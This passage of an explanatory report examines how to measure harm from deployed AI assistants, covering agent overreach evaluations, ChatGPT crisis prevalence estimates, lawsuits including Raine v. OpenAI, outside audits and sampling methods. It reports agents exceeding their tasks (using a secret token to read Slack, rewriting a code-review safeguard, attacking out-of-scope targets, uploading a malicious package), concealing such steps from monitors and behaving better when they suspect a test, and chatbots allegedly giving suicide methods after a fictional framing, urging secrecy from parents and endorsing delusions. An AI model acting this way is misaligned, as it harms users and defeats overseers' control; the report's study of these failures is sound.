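| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
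| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate by more than half without any retraining, but it did nothing for Astra's data leaks.

A model that did nothing would get a perfect score, as it would on a refusal test. OpenAI's table doesn't include the share of tasks each model finished, so Astra may have scored better partly by doing less.

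Even for dangerous requests, a refusal rate measured in chat could make a model look safer than it is when it operates a computer. In Anthropic's pilot tests, Claude Opus 4.6 used an Excel spreadsheet to give detailed instructions for making mustard gas. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's finding that some kinds of misuse were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions".

To estimate how often an agent overreaches in normal work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a replacement, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then flagged serious cases, defined as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times, or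 about once in 740.

In two of the flagged cases, users asked Astra for ordinary engineering work. One user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. In the other case, a safeguard allowed only reviewed code to go live, and Astra rewrote the script to make an exception.

These rates are a better guide to real use than the results on difficult tasks, though OpenAI's engineers are not typical users. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. But when OpenAI left out the cases where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

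### Are these failures of competence or of safety?

Someone could object that a wrong diagnosis or a misjudged click is a failure of competence, and that safety tests should be about dangerous requests. Competence failures do differ from policy failures. In a competence failure, the assistant tries to do something its rules allow and does it badly, as with the advice to lie down in a dark room. In a policy failure, it does something the rules forbid, or the rules permit something they shouldn't. Astra's use of the secret token was a policy failure, even though it was skilfully done.

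Someone with a bleed around the brain who stays at home on a chatbot's advice is in the same danger whether the chatbot lacked knowledge or broke a rule. A measure of harm that leaves out competence failures will therefore be too low.

The objection is more persuasive about remedies. A medical chatbot needs to ask about missing symptoms and make its most important suggestion hard to overlook, and its developer needs to test it with real people. An agent that overreaches needs narrower permissions and clearer limits. When AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment, the model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Teaching Astra more about cybersecurity would probably not have had that effect.

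Greater competence can make overreach worse, because a more capable model might succeed at a harmful action where a weaker one would fail. Anthropic considers the false tip and similar cases much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. In one of those, the more capable Mythos 5 went to "extensive lengths" to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software.

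Some failures don't fit neatly into either category. In the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. This looks like a factual mistake, but a convenient one, because it let the model continue the task. Anthropic calls it biased reasoning and lists it as an alignment problem, alongside a reckless willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task. OpenAI likewise warns that subtle misbehaviour can be hard to tell from an honest mistake when a monitor checks only a model's actions. A company that counted only proven policy failures would therefore leave out cases whose cause it couldn't establish.

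Agents leave records of what they did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and took some step to conceal it. In 5 cases, the concealment could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Bad medical advice is harder to trace, because the chatbot's record usually ends before the patient decides whether to go to hospital.

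## What do usage records, lawsuits and outside tests show about deployed assistants?

AI companies keep records of what users ask their assistants and what the assistants reply. Outsiders see some of these conversations when a user or a bereaved family sues. Otherwise, they have to pose as users and collect replies themselves.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

The broadest figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates what percentage of users show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. The last column below converts these percentages to numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that month.

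| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | People in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. One person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count some people twice.

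These are estimates of prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which something occurs. They give some information about n(x), the number of times people send each kind of request, which a refusal test leaves out. At ChatGPT's size, an event that affects one user in 700 involves more than a million people every week.

But the table counts people who needed a careful reply, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in crisis without a chatbot, and some may have got useful support from it. With so many suicidal users, some will die by suicide whatever ChatGPT writes, so a death after a conversation doesn't by itself show that the conversation contributed.

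The counts are also uncertain because the events are rare. OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is very accurate. Suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users really had signs of psychosis or mania, and the system detected 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 320,000 people correctly and 240,000 by mistake. The total would match the table's 560,000, but 43% of the flags would be wrong and the system would have missed 80,000 people. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

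### The reported improvement in ChatGPT's replies

OpenAI published these estimates with an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It reported that the new version gave 65% to 80% fewer inadequate replies in these conversations. OpenAI counted a reply as inadequate if it did not fully follow the company's detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, which the company had reviewed with outside clinicians.

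OpenAI measured the change in three ways. For its automated tests it published the share of good replies, which rose from 27% to 92% on mental health, for example. To make the results comparable, the table gives the reduction in inadequate replies for all three:

| Subject | Real conversations, compared with GPT-5 in August | Hard automated tests, compared with GPT-5 in August | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
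|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The improvement is hard to dismiss because all nine figures show it, though its size is much less certain. The clinicians found the smallest reductions, but they compared the new version with an older model, so their figures don't directly contradict the others. They were also judging difficult cases, and any two of them agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

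The real gain is probably smaller than the automated tests suggest. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new version would tend to do better on them even if it were no better in general. OpenAI also used its guides both to train the model and to grade it.

The figures for real conversations are the most relevant, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it graded those conversations or how common inadequate replies were before the 65% cut. If 10% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning had been getting an inadequate reply each week, the cut would spare 78,000 people a week, but if the share had been 1%, it would spare 7,800. Some inadequate replies would also have done no harm, and the clinicians did not follow up with any users.

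OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the older safety tests had revealed little about these conversations. When testers used jailbreaks to request violent content, 94.2% of the August version's replies contained nothing that OpenAI prohibits. The same model scored 27.3% on the new mental-health test. That test is deliberately harder, so the two scores aren't comparable measures of safety. But OpenAI did not have the mental-health test when it released the August version, and the older results gave readers no reason to suspect a problem.

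OpenAI has since made tests of emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies a standard part of its releases. These tests target this kind of harm better than refusal tests do, but the ChatGPT update of August 2026 showed that their scores may not match what OpenAI sees in live use.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Who's in Charge?*, an automated analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a user's view of reality, push them towards value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their own values.

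Severe cases were rare. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to distort a user's view of reality, about 1 in 2,100 had the potential to distort value judgments, and about 1 in 6,000 had the potential to distort actions. In a sample of 1.5 million, that is roughly 1,150, 710 and 250 conversations. The rates were much higher when people discussed relationships or how to live.

In some of these conversations, Claude emphatically agreed with users that people were persecuting them. In others, it passed moral judgment on a partner or relative it knew only from the user's account, or wrote an entire personal message that the user apparently sent unchanged. Refusal tests don't normally include such conversations.

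Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Ratings were below average when there were signs that the user had acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts, but users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. A company that waits for complaints will therefore hear from some of the people who regret a message they sent, but probably not from those who have become convinced of a conspiracy.

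This result fits the experiments in which people preferred flattering answers, and it comes from ordinary use rather than a laboratory. But only some users rate their conversations, and the researchers measured the potential for harm from the text alone. They also found that disempowerment potential had become more common over time but could not establish why. Claude may have changed, or people may have started bringing it more personal problems.

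Anthropic's 1 in 1,300 and OpenAI's 0.07% (about 1 in 1,400) aren't comparable, even though they are close. OpenAI counted users who showed symptoms, regardless of how well ChatGPT replied, while Anthropic counted conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, whether or not that person was ill.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Company records contain many conversations but hardly any outcomes. In a lawsuit, the outcome is usually known, and the parties dispute what caused it.

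Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes at length from his conversations with GPT-4o. The plaintiffs' side chose the excerpts, and the complaint's claims are allegations.

According to the complaint, Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, soon began confiding in it, and by March 2025 was spending nearly four hours a day on it. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him in detail, and that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. OpenAI's systems allegedly never stopped a conversation, and a photograph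 he sent shortly before his death, showing the means he was about to use, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk.

If these figures are right, the software often detected the danger but no decisive action followed. OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account raised a similar problem, although the company did ban it.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used it. Insurance Journal (2025) adds that the referrals were to "crisis resources and trusted individuals". The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argues he broke its terms of use and repeatedly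 disguised his intentions to get past the safeguards.

Both sides could be right about what ChatGPT wrote. The complaint by Raine's parents describes replies that suggested he seek help and then continued the discussion. In one exchange, ChatGPT at first resisted a question about a method and gave him crisis resources, but it provided the information after he said he was creating a fictional character. OpenAI can cite this exchange as a referral and as evidence that he evaded a safeguard, while his parents can cite it as evidence that the safeguard failed after one sentence. They also allege that ChatGPT had suggested the fictional framing to him earlier.

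A test that graded only ChatGPT's first reply would have recorded a success. A count of referrals over the whole seven months would also look reassuring, at more than 100, but a referral doesn't cancel the replies that follow it. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem on the day the Raines first sued. In a statement quoted in the complaint, it said that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but that after many messages it "might eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards".

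The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's tests had hidden this weakness. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several turns. The lawyers attribute the drop to the longer conversations. That is probably part of the explanation, but the later test appears to belong to a set that OpenAI deliberately made difficult, so harder prompts may also have lowered the score.

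Some of the most disturbing replies in the complaint contained no instructions. When Raine described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was wise to avoid opening up to her for now. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the evidence hidden. These replies may have done as much damage as the technical information, because they discouraged him from turning to people who could have intervened.

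### Would a stricter refusal rule have helped?

The Raines argue that it would. According to their complaint, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content from July 2022 to May 2024. OpenAI then allegedly instructed it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content.

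This is a strong argument for refusing requests about methods. Whatever else contributed to his death, a chatbot that consistently refused those questions would not have given him the answers the complaint describes. He would have had to look for them elsewhere, though he might have found them.

The argument is weaker for the rest of what he wrote. The old rule, as quoted in the complaint, applied to content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A boy who asks whether to confide in his mother isn't requesting such content, so the rule might not have applied. If ChatGPT had refused to discuss the subject with him, he might have talked to someone else or to nobody. He needed it to withhold the information and encourage him to tell his parents, and a refusal rate would measure only the withholding.

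The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), on a petition to coordinate the ChatGPT product liability cases, lists the case with several others. In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of such suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift expects the litigation to last for years. On 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The coordinated cases were therefore still at an early stage, and a finding on what caused Raine's death may be a long way off.

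### The states' lawsuits

At least ten US states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, starting with Florida. The Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company and Altman of aggressively marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with "Not so", in response to OpenAI's web page about parental controls.

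On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT encouraged children to disclose personal information while sometimes discouraging them from sharing it with their families. The Raines made a similar allegation about their son and his mother.

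OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people lead the industry. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra safeguards and parental controls. Oregon sued a month after the eight states did, alleging that OpenAI knowingly endangers teenagers. The state wants stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion in damages, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

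Refusal tests cover only part of what the states allege. They normally include requests for help with an attack or a suicide, but not the friendly tone, reinforced delusions or emotional dependence that are central to the states' account of why people trusted ChatGPT's worse advice.

The lawsuits are weaker evidence about how much harm occurred. All eight states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safer than it was. They could prove that its marketing claims were misleading without establishing how many residents ChatGPT had injured, and a settlement might leave even the first point undecided.

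### Lawsuits over medical advice

Several people have sued over answers that allegedly seemed helpful but were wrong. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington state, alleges that he was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports his claims that the chatbot helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor.

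Two other lawsuits allege even more serious physical harm. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor claims that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug, and that she later died. They argue that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

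In these allegations, real patients acted on what they read, whereas the medical trial by Bean and colleagues used invented scenarios. But unlike the trial, a lawsuit has no control group. Some patients ignore their doctors or delay treatment without consulting a chatbot, and the published summaries don't show what these three would otherwise have done.

### Why lawsuits can't give a rate of harm

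Dozens of lawsuits among hundreds of millions of users don't establish that serious harm is extremely rare, because they may be a small fraction of the real cases. The Raines found their son's conversations only because they searched his devices after his death, and they argue in their complaint that ChatGPT's role would otherwise have stayed hidden. Other families may never look, may be unable to unlock a phone, or may not want a public court case. People who still believe a delusion that a chatbot encouraged are also unlikely to sue over it.

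Lawsuits can also overstate harm. Lawyers choose cases with shocking transcripts and sympathetic clients, and the harm in some of these cases may turn out to have had other causes. The number of suits also depends on publicity and on how many lawyers are looking for clients. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits on one day in October, two days after the eight states sued. A rise in lawsuits therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT is becoming more dangerous, especially since many concern models that OpenAI has replaced.

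Lawsuits are most useful for showing how harm might happen. They can uncover months of conversation, internal documents and testimony that no outside researcher could otherwise obtain. Testers can then check whether current products still behave the same way.

### A Canadian audit of four chatbots

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI for harms that a Canadian bill would regulate. These include encouraging children to harm themselves, bullying them, inciting violence and supporting terrorism. It left out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons.

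An AI model played the user. It began each conversation with an innocent cover story and moved gradually towards the harmful request. A second model, from a company whose products were not in the test, graded each reply with the StrongREJECT rubric. An attack counted as successful if any reply in the conversation scored at least 0.75 out of 1.

Of 420 conversations, 145 (35%) ended in success for the attacker. The average conceals enormous differences between products. The researchers tested most of them both in the public app and through the interface that software developers use:

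| Product | Developer interface | Public app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2% | About 7% |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |

The figure for Claude's app is the total minus the other results, assuming 60 conversations for each entry. With samples of that size, chance could easily explain the difference between Gemini's two figures, but not the gap between Gemini and Claude.

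Steel and colleagues conclude that the gap reflects design choices, since some companies have already closed it. Their results support this for the harms they tested. Meta's app, for instance, uses a classifier to block requests before the model can answer. The reason ChatGPT did better in its app is less clear. The app mostly served a smaller model than the one the researchers tested through the developer interface, so the model, the app's safeguards or both may explain the difference.

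The audit deliberately left out mistaken refusals, such as turning away a teenager who asks for help. The researchers argue that a company has a commercial reason to fix excessive refusals, because frustrated users leave, while a user harmed by a chatbot rarely leaves and often nobody else finds out. This is a good reason for outsiders to test for harmful answers, but competition won't necessarily correct every mistaken refusal, because a suicidal teenager who gives up after one is also unlikely to complain.

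### Tests with simulated children

Other testers have posed as children. Steel and colleagues cite two studies by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. In *Fake Friend*, ChatGPT gave a simulated 13-year-old advice on self-harm within two minutes and wrote a full suicide plan within 65 minutes. In *Killer Apps*, eight of ten AI products regularly helped simulated 13-year-olds who were planning violence.

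The same group, under the name Center for Countering Digital Harm, released *Safety Not Found* in November 2026. The report classified 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children as harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). ChatGPT also wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old.

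The group campaigns for regulation and says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit, so it has a stake in the subject. That doesn't make the replies less real, but the 41% depends on which prompts the group chose and what it counted as harmful, and the news summary doesn't give the number of responses. The figure therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers to the questions children actually ask.

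The finding about parents may be more important. OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child appeared to be in crisis, but the group reports that ChatGPT failed to do so in almost every case. Testers can check this kind of promise without knowing how often real children need it, because the alert should be sent every time a child appears to be in crisis. A refusal test would detect neither this failure nor a company's decision not to call the police.

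### Failures and prevalence

Tests with simulated users can show that a failure is possible and that a product fails more often than its competitors under the same conditions. Estimating how often the failure happens in real life also requires knowing how common such conversations are. Suppose a chatbot fails in 40% of test conversations. It would fail 40 times per million real conversations if one in 10,000 resembled the test, but only 0.04 times per million if one in 10 million did.

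Simulations can exaggerate the danger if the simulated users are unusually determined. Steel and colleagues say their attacker knows how to overcome resistance and doesn't represent someone naively asking for information. Simulations can also make a product look safer than it is, because short tests don't reproduce a long relationship between a user and a chatbot. The audit used new accounts with no history, whereas ChatGPT could remember what Raine had told it, and the complaint alleges that he and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

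OpenAI's estimates of prevalence do not supply the missing number. Multiplying its 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning by the 41% from *Safety Not Found* gives almost 500,000 people a week, but that figure is meaningless. The 1.2 million are users of all ages, their messages may be nothing like the testers' prompts, and OpenAI had changed ChatGPT several times in the year between the two publications.

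Even a correct multiplication would give the number of bad replies, not the number of people hurt by them. No published study has followed a representative group of users to see what happened to them. OpenAI has not reported how many of the people it flagged later found treatment, attempted suicide or recovered, or whether those who received worse replies fared worse. The published evidence is consistent with chatbots causing anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands of serious injuries a year.

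## What measurements would follow harm more closely?

A company could estimate harm more precisely by grading random samples of real conversations, running trials, and asking users what happened to them afterwards. Measuring effects on people's lives comes closer to harm than grading only the assistant's text, but it takes longer and usually costs more.

### Grading a sample of real conversations

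The simplest improvement on a refusal test is to grade real user conversations. A company samples them at random from production traffic, removes identifying details, and has graders decide whether each reply could have contributed to harm. The graders also rate how severe each failure is, as OpenAI did for answers to its biology prompts. Because the sample is random, common requests count for more than rare ones.

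Suppose graders read 10,000 conversations and find 40 minor failures, 5 moderate ones and 1 severe one. If the company gives these weights of 1, 10 and 100, the total is 40 + 50 + 100 = 190, or 19 points per 1,000 conversations. More than half of that score comes from a single conversation. If the sample had missed it, the score would have been 9. A severity-weighted rate therefore needs a larger sample than a plain failure rate. The company should also publish the three counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

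Most of the cost is paying human graders. Grading 10,000 conversations at five minutes each would take about 830 hours. AI graders are much cheaper, but they are less reliable at judging harm than at spotting refusals.

Graders still have to guess what the user did next. They will also miss harm that builds up over weeks unless the company samples users and reads a month of each user's conversations together. A company could make its score look better by choosing low weights or by leaving out voice chats, less common languages or business customers. An outside auditor who drew the sample could prevent those omissions.

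### Prevalence on YouTube

YouTube has used random samples to estimate prevalence for several years. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains that YouTube's enforcement reports, which began in 2018, included the number of videos it removed. It removed nearly 9.6 million between January and March 2021. A removal count has the same weakness as a refusal count. It rises when YouTube catches more bad videos or when people upload more of them, and it doesn't show how many bad videos people watched.

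YouTube therefore added the violative view rate, its estimate of the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes how the company calculates it:

1. A classifier scores videos for how likely they are to break the rules.
2. YouTube sorts views into five groups, four by level of risk and one for videos without a score.
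3. Each day it draws thousands of views at random, taking more from the risky groups than their share of traffic.
4. Trained reviewers judge each sampled video.
5. YouTube weights each group's violation rate by the group's share of all views and adds up the results.

The classifier only affects which groups of videos reviewers sample most heavily. If it wrongly puts a bad video in the lowest-risk group, reviewers may still draw that video, and it then counts with the full weight of its group. Classifier mistakes therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

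Barnett illustrates the gain with a poll of 200 people on a policy that 9.5% support. A simple random sample has a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points and would include about 20 people from a small group that is evenly split on the policy. If the pollster instead samples 40 people from that group and reweights the answers, the margin falls to 3.4 points.

For the first quarter of 2021, YouTube estimated a rate of 18 views in every 10,000, plus or minus one. Barnett judged the method statistically sound. Google paid for his assessment, and he had no access to the underlying data and did not check the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

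An AI company could use the same method to estimate how often its assistant's replies endorse a delusion. Each reply would take longer to review, because a reviewer may have to read hundreds of messages to understand it.

The violative view rate still doesn't measure harm, because it counts a few seconds of a mildly offensive video as much as a full viewing of one that teaches a child to self-harm. The rate also depends on the company's rules. Google's *Transparency Report* warns that the rate will rise if YouTube bans a new type of content, and a company could lower its rate by permitting something it used to prohibit. If OpenAI stopped prohibiting self-harm content, as the Raines allege, a rate based on its rules would have fallen without any change in ChatGPT's replies. A company that changes its rules should therefore publish the rate under both the old and new rules for a while.

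### How many conversations are enough?

Suppose graders read n randomly chosen conversations and find no instance of some serious event. The event may still happen, only too rarely to have turned up. If its true rate is p, the chance of n conversations without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, graders need to read about 300,000 conversations without finding an event. At 4,000 a day, the figure Barnett used to model YouTube's sampling, that would take 75 days. At five minutes each, the conversations would take 25,000 hours to read, or roughly 14 years of one person's work.

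Even then, a product with a billion conversations a year could have almost 10,000 such events. The calculation also assumes that graders recognise every event they read. If they miss half, they need to read 600,000 conversations to support the same claim.

### Correcting a classifier's count

A company can avoid most of that reading by running a classifier over all its traffic, but it then has to correct for the classifier's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The flags include both real events and false alarms:

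flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Rearranging gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a classifier flags 0.30% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.8%. The true prevalence is then

(0.003 + 0.998 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.001 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 0.125%.

In a million conversations, the classifier would flag 3,000. About 1,000 of those would be real events and 2,000 would be false alarms. The classifier would also miss another 250 real events. A company that published the raw rate of 0.30% would overstate the true rate, about 0.125%, by a factor of 2.4.

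For rare events, the estimated prevalence depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. If the specificity is 99.9% instead of 99.8%, the estimate doubles to 0.25%. If it is 99.7%, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag. If the company had measured the specificity by running the classifier on 10,000 conversations that people had labelled harmless, it would know the false-alarm rate only to within about 0.09 percentage points, so the true prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.23%.

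A company could also make its product look safer by setting the classifier to flag fewer conversations. Readers can detect this only if the company publishes the classifier's sensitivity and specificity each time. YouTube's method is more robust because people check samples of what the classifier labels safe as well as what it labels risky.

### Long simulated conversations

Sampling real traffic reveals a fault only after users have encountered it, so developers also need tests they can run before release. To test for harm to vulnerable people, clinicians can write profiles of users with, for example, early psychosis or suicidal thoughts. An AI model then plays each user over hundreds of messages while graders check whether the assistant's replies get worse.

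Running the conversations is fairly cheap, and much of the cost is the clinicians' time. Most existing tests, such as the 12- to 20-turn ones on delusions, are too short to reproduce months of daily use. A better test would use the public app with its memory switched on and spread the conversation over several simulated weeks.

Simulated users may not behave like real ones, as the medical trial by Bean and colleagues and OpenAI's August 2026 update to ChatGPT both suggest. This is the main weakness of testing with simulations, so testers should regularly check whether the failures they find also appear in samples of real traffic.

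Developers can inflate their scores on these tests by training on the same characters. Outside testers can make this harder by keeping the characters secret and replacing them after each release. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real person.

### Randomised trials with human outcomes

A trial can measure whether an assistant changes people, rather than just what it writes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is a good model, although it is about political opinion and not injury.

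The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three US states. Participants spent four weeks getting familiar with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version had secret instructions that, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, it should argue against the participant's view. The other participants used an ordinary version. Participants chose what to talk about, but the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

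At the end, some of those who had used the ordinary version had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. This is how most earlier studies had measured persuasion, so the trial could compare the two methods on similar people:

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

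The open conversation shows how strongly a persuasive chatbot affects someone who is already discussing the subject. The eight-week result also reflects how often the subject comes up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations in the persuasion group, and 40% of that group never encountered it. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter it, so when only a third had after five weeks, they added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to the app.

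Rarity explains only part of the gap. For people who did receive a persuasive message, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark probably persuades people less than a sustained argument.

Multiplying the laboratory effect by the number of users would have overestimated the real effect about tenfold. Laboratory studies could underestimate other harms, such as emotional dependence, which might build up over months of use and hardly appear after one conversation.

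In the trial, the researchers also reran participants' earlier conversations with the persuasive instructions to predict who would meet the most persuasion. This simulation predicted what the chatbot would write, but not how it would affect people. Participants in the top third for predicted persuasion went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

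Usage figures would not have helped a company find the problem, because people in the persuasion group sent about as many messages as the others. They also trusted the chatbot about as much. They rated it as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it only when the researchers asked.

A trial to measure harm could keep this design but track loneliness, sleep, money lost or delays in seeing a doctor. Researchers can't ethically tell an assistant to harm people, but they can compare the current version with one they expect to be safer, such as a less sycophantic one. That way, nobody gets a worse assistant than the public already has.

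Trials work best for fairly common harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1 case in 1,000 people to 2, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group. For a doubling from 1 in 10,000, it needs about 235,000 in each. University researchers can't recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could.

Dropout can also bias a trial's results. About 19% of the participants in the persuasion trial did not complete the final survey. In a mental health trial, someone in crisis may be especially likely to stop answering. A company could also get a reassuring result by recruiting healthy volunteers, stopping after a week or publishing only favorable outcomes. Velez and colleagues registered their main comparisons in advance, which makes selective publication easier to detect.

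### Following up with users

A follow-up study starts with people who were already using the product, whereas trials usually recruit volunteers and may pay them to use it. The company asks a random sample of users for permission to contact them later, and perhaps to consult their medical records. A month after someone asks about chest pain, for example, a researcher could write to find out whether that person saw a doctor and what the diagnosis was.

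A study of users' medical records would supply the outcomes that company records lack. It would be slow, and independent researchers would need to run it, because few people would want to give those records to an AI company.

Users who agree to take part in a survey may differ from those who decline. Suppose a company invites 10,000 users, 4,000 agree, and 20 of those (0.5%) report serious harm. If the rate were three times as high among the 6,000 who declined, there would be another 90 cases, and the rate among all 10,000 would be 1.1%. Someone who has died can't answer a survey, so a study of suicide would also need death records.

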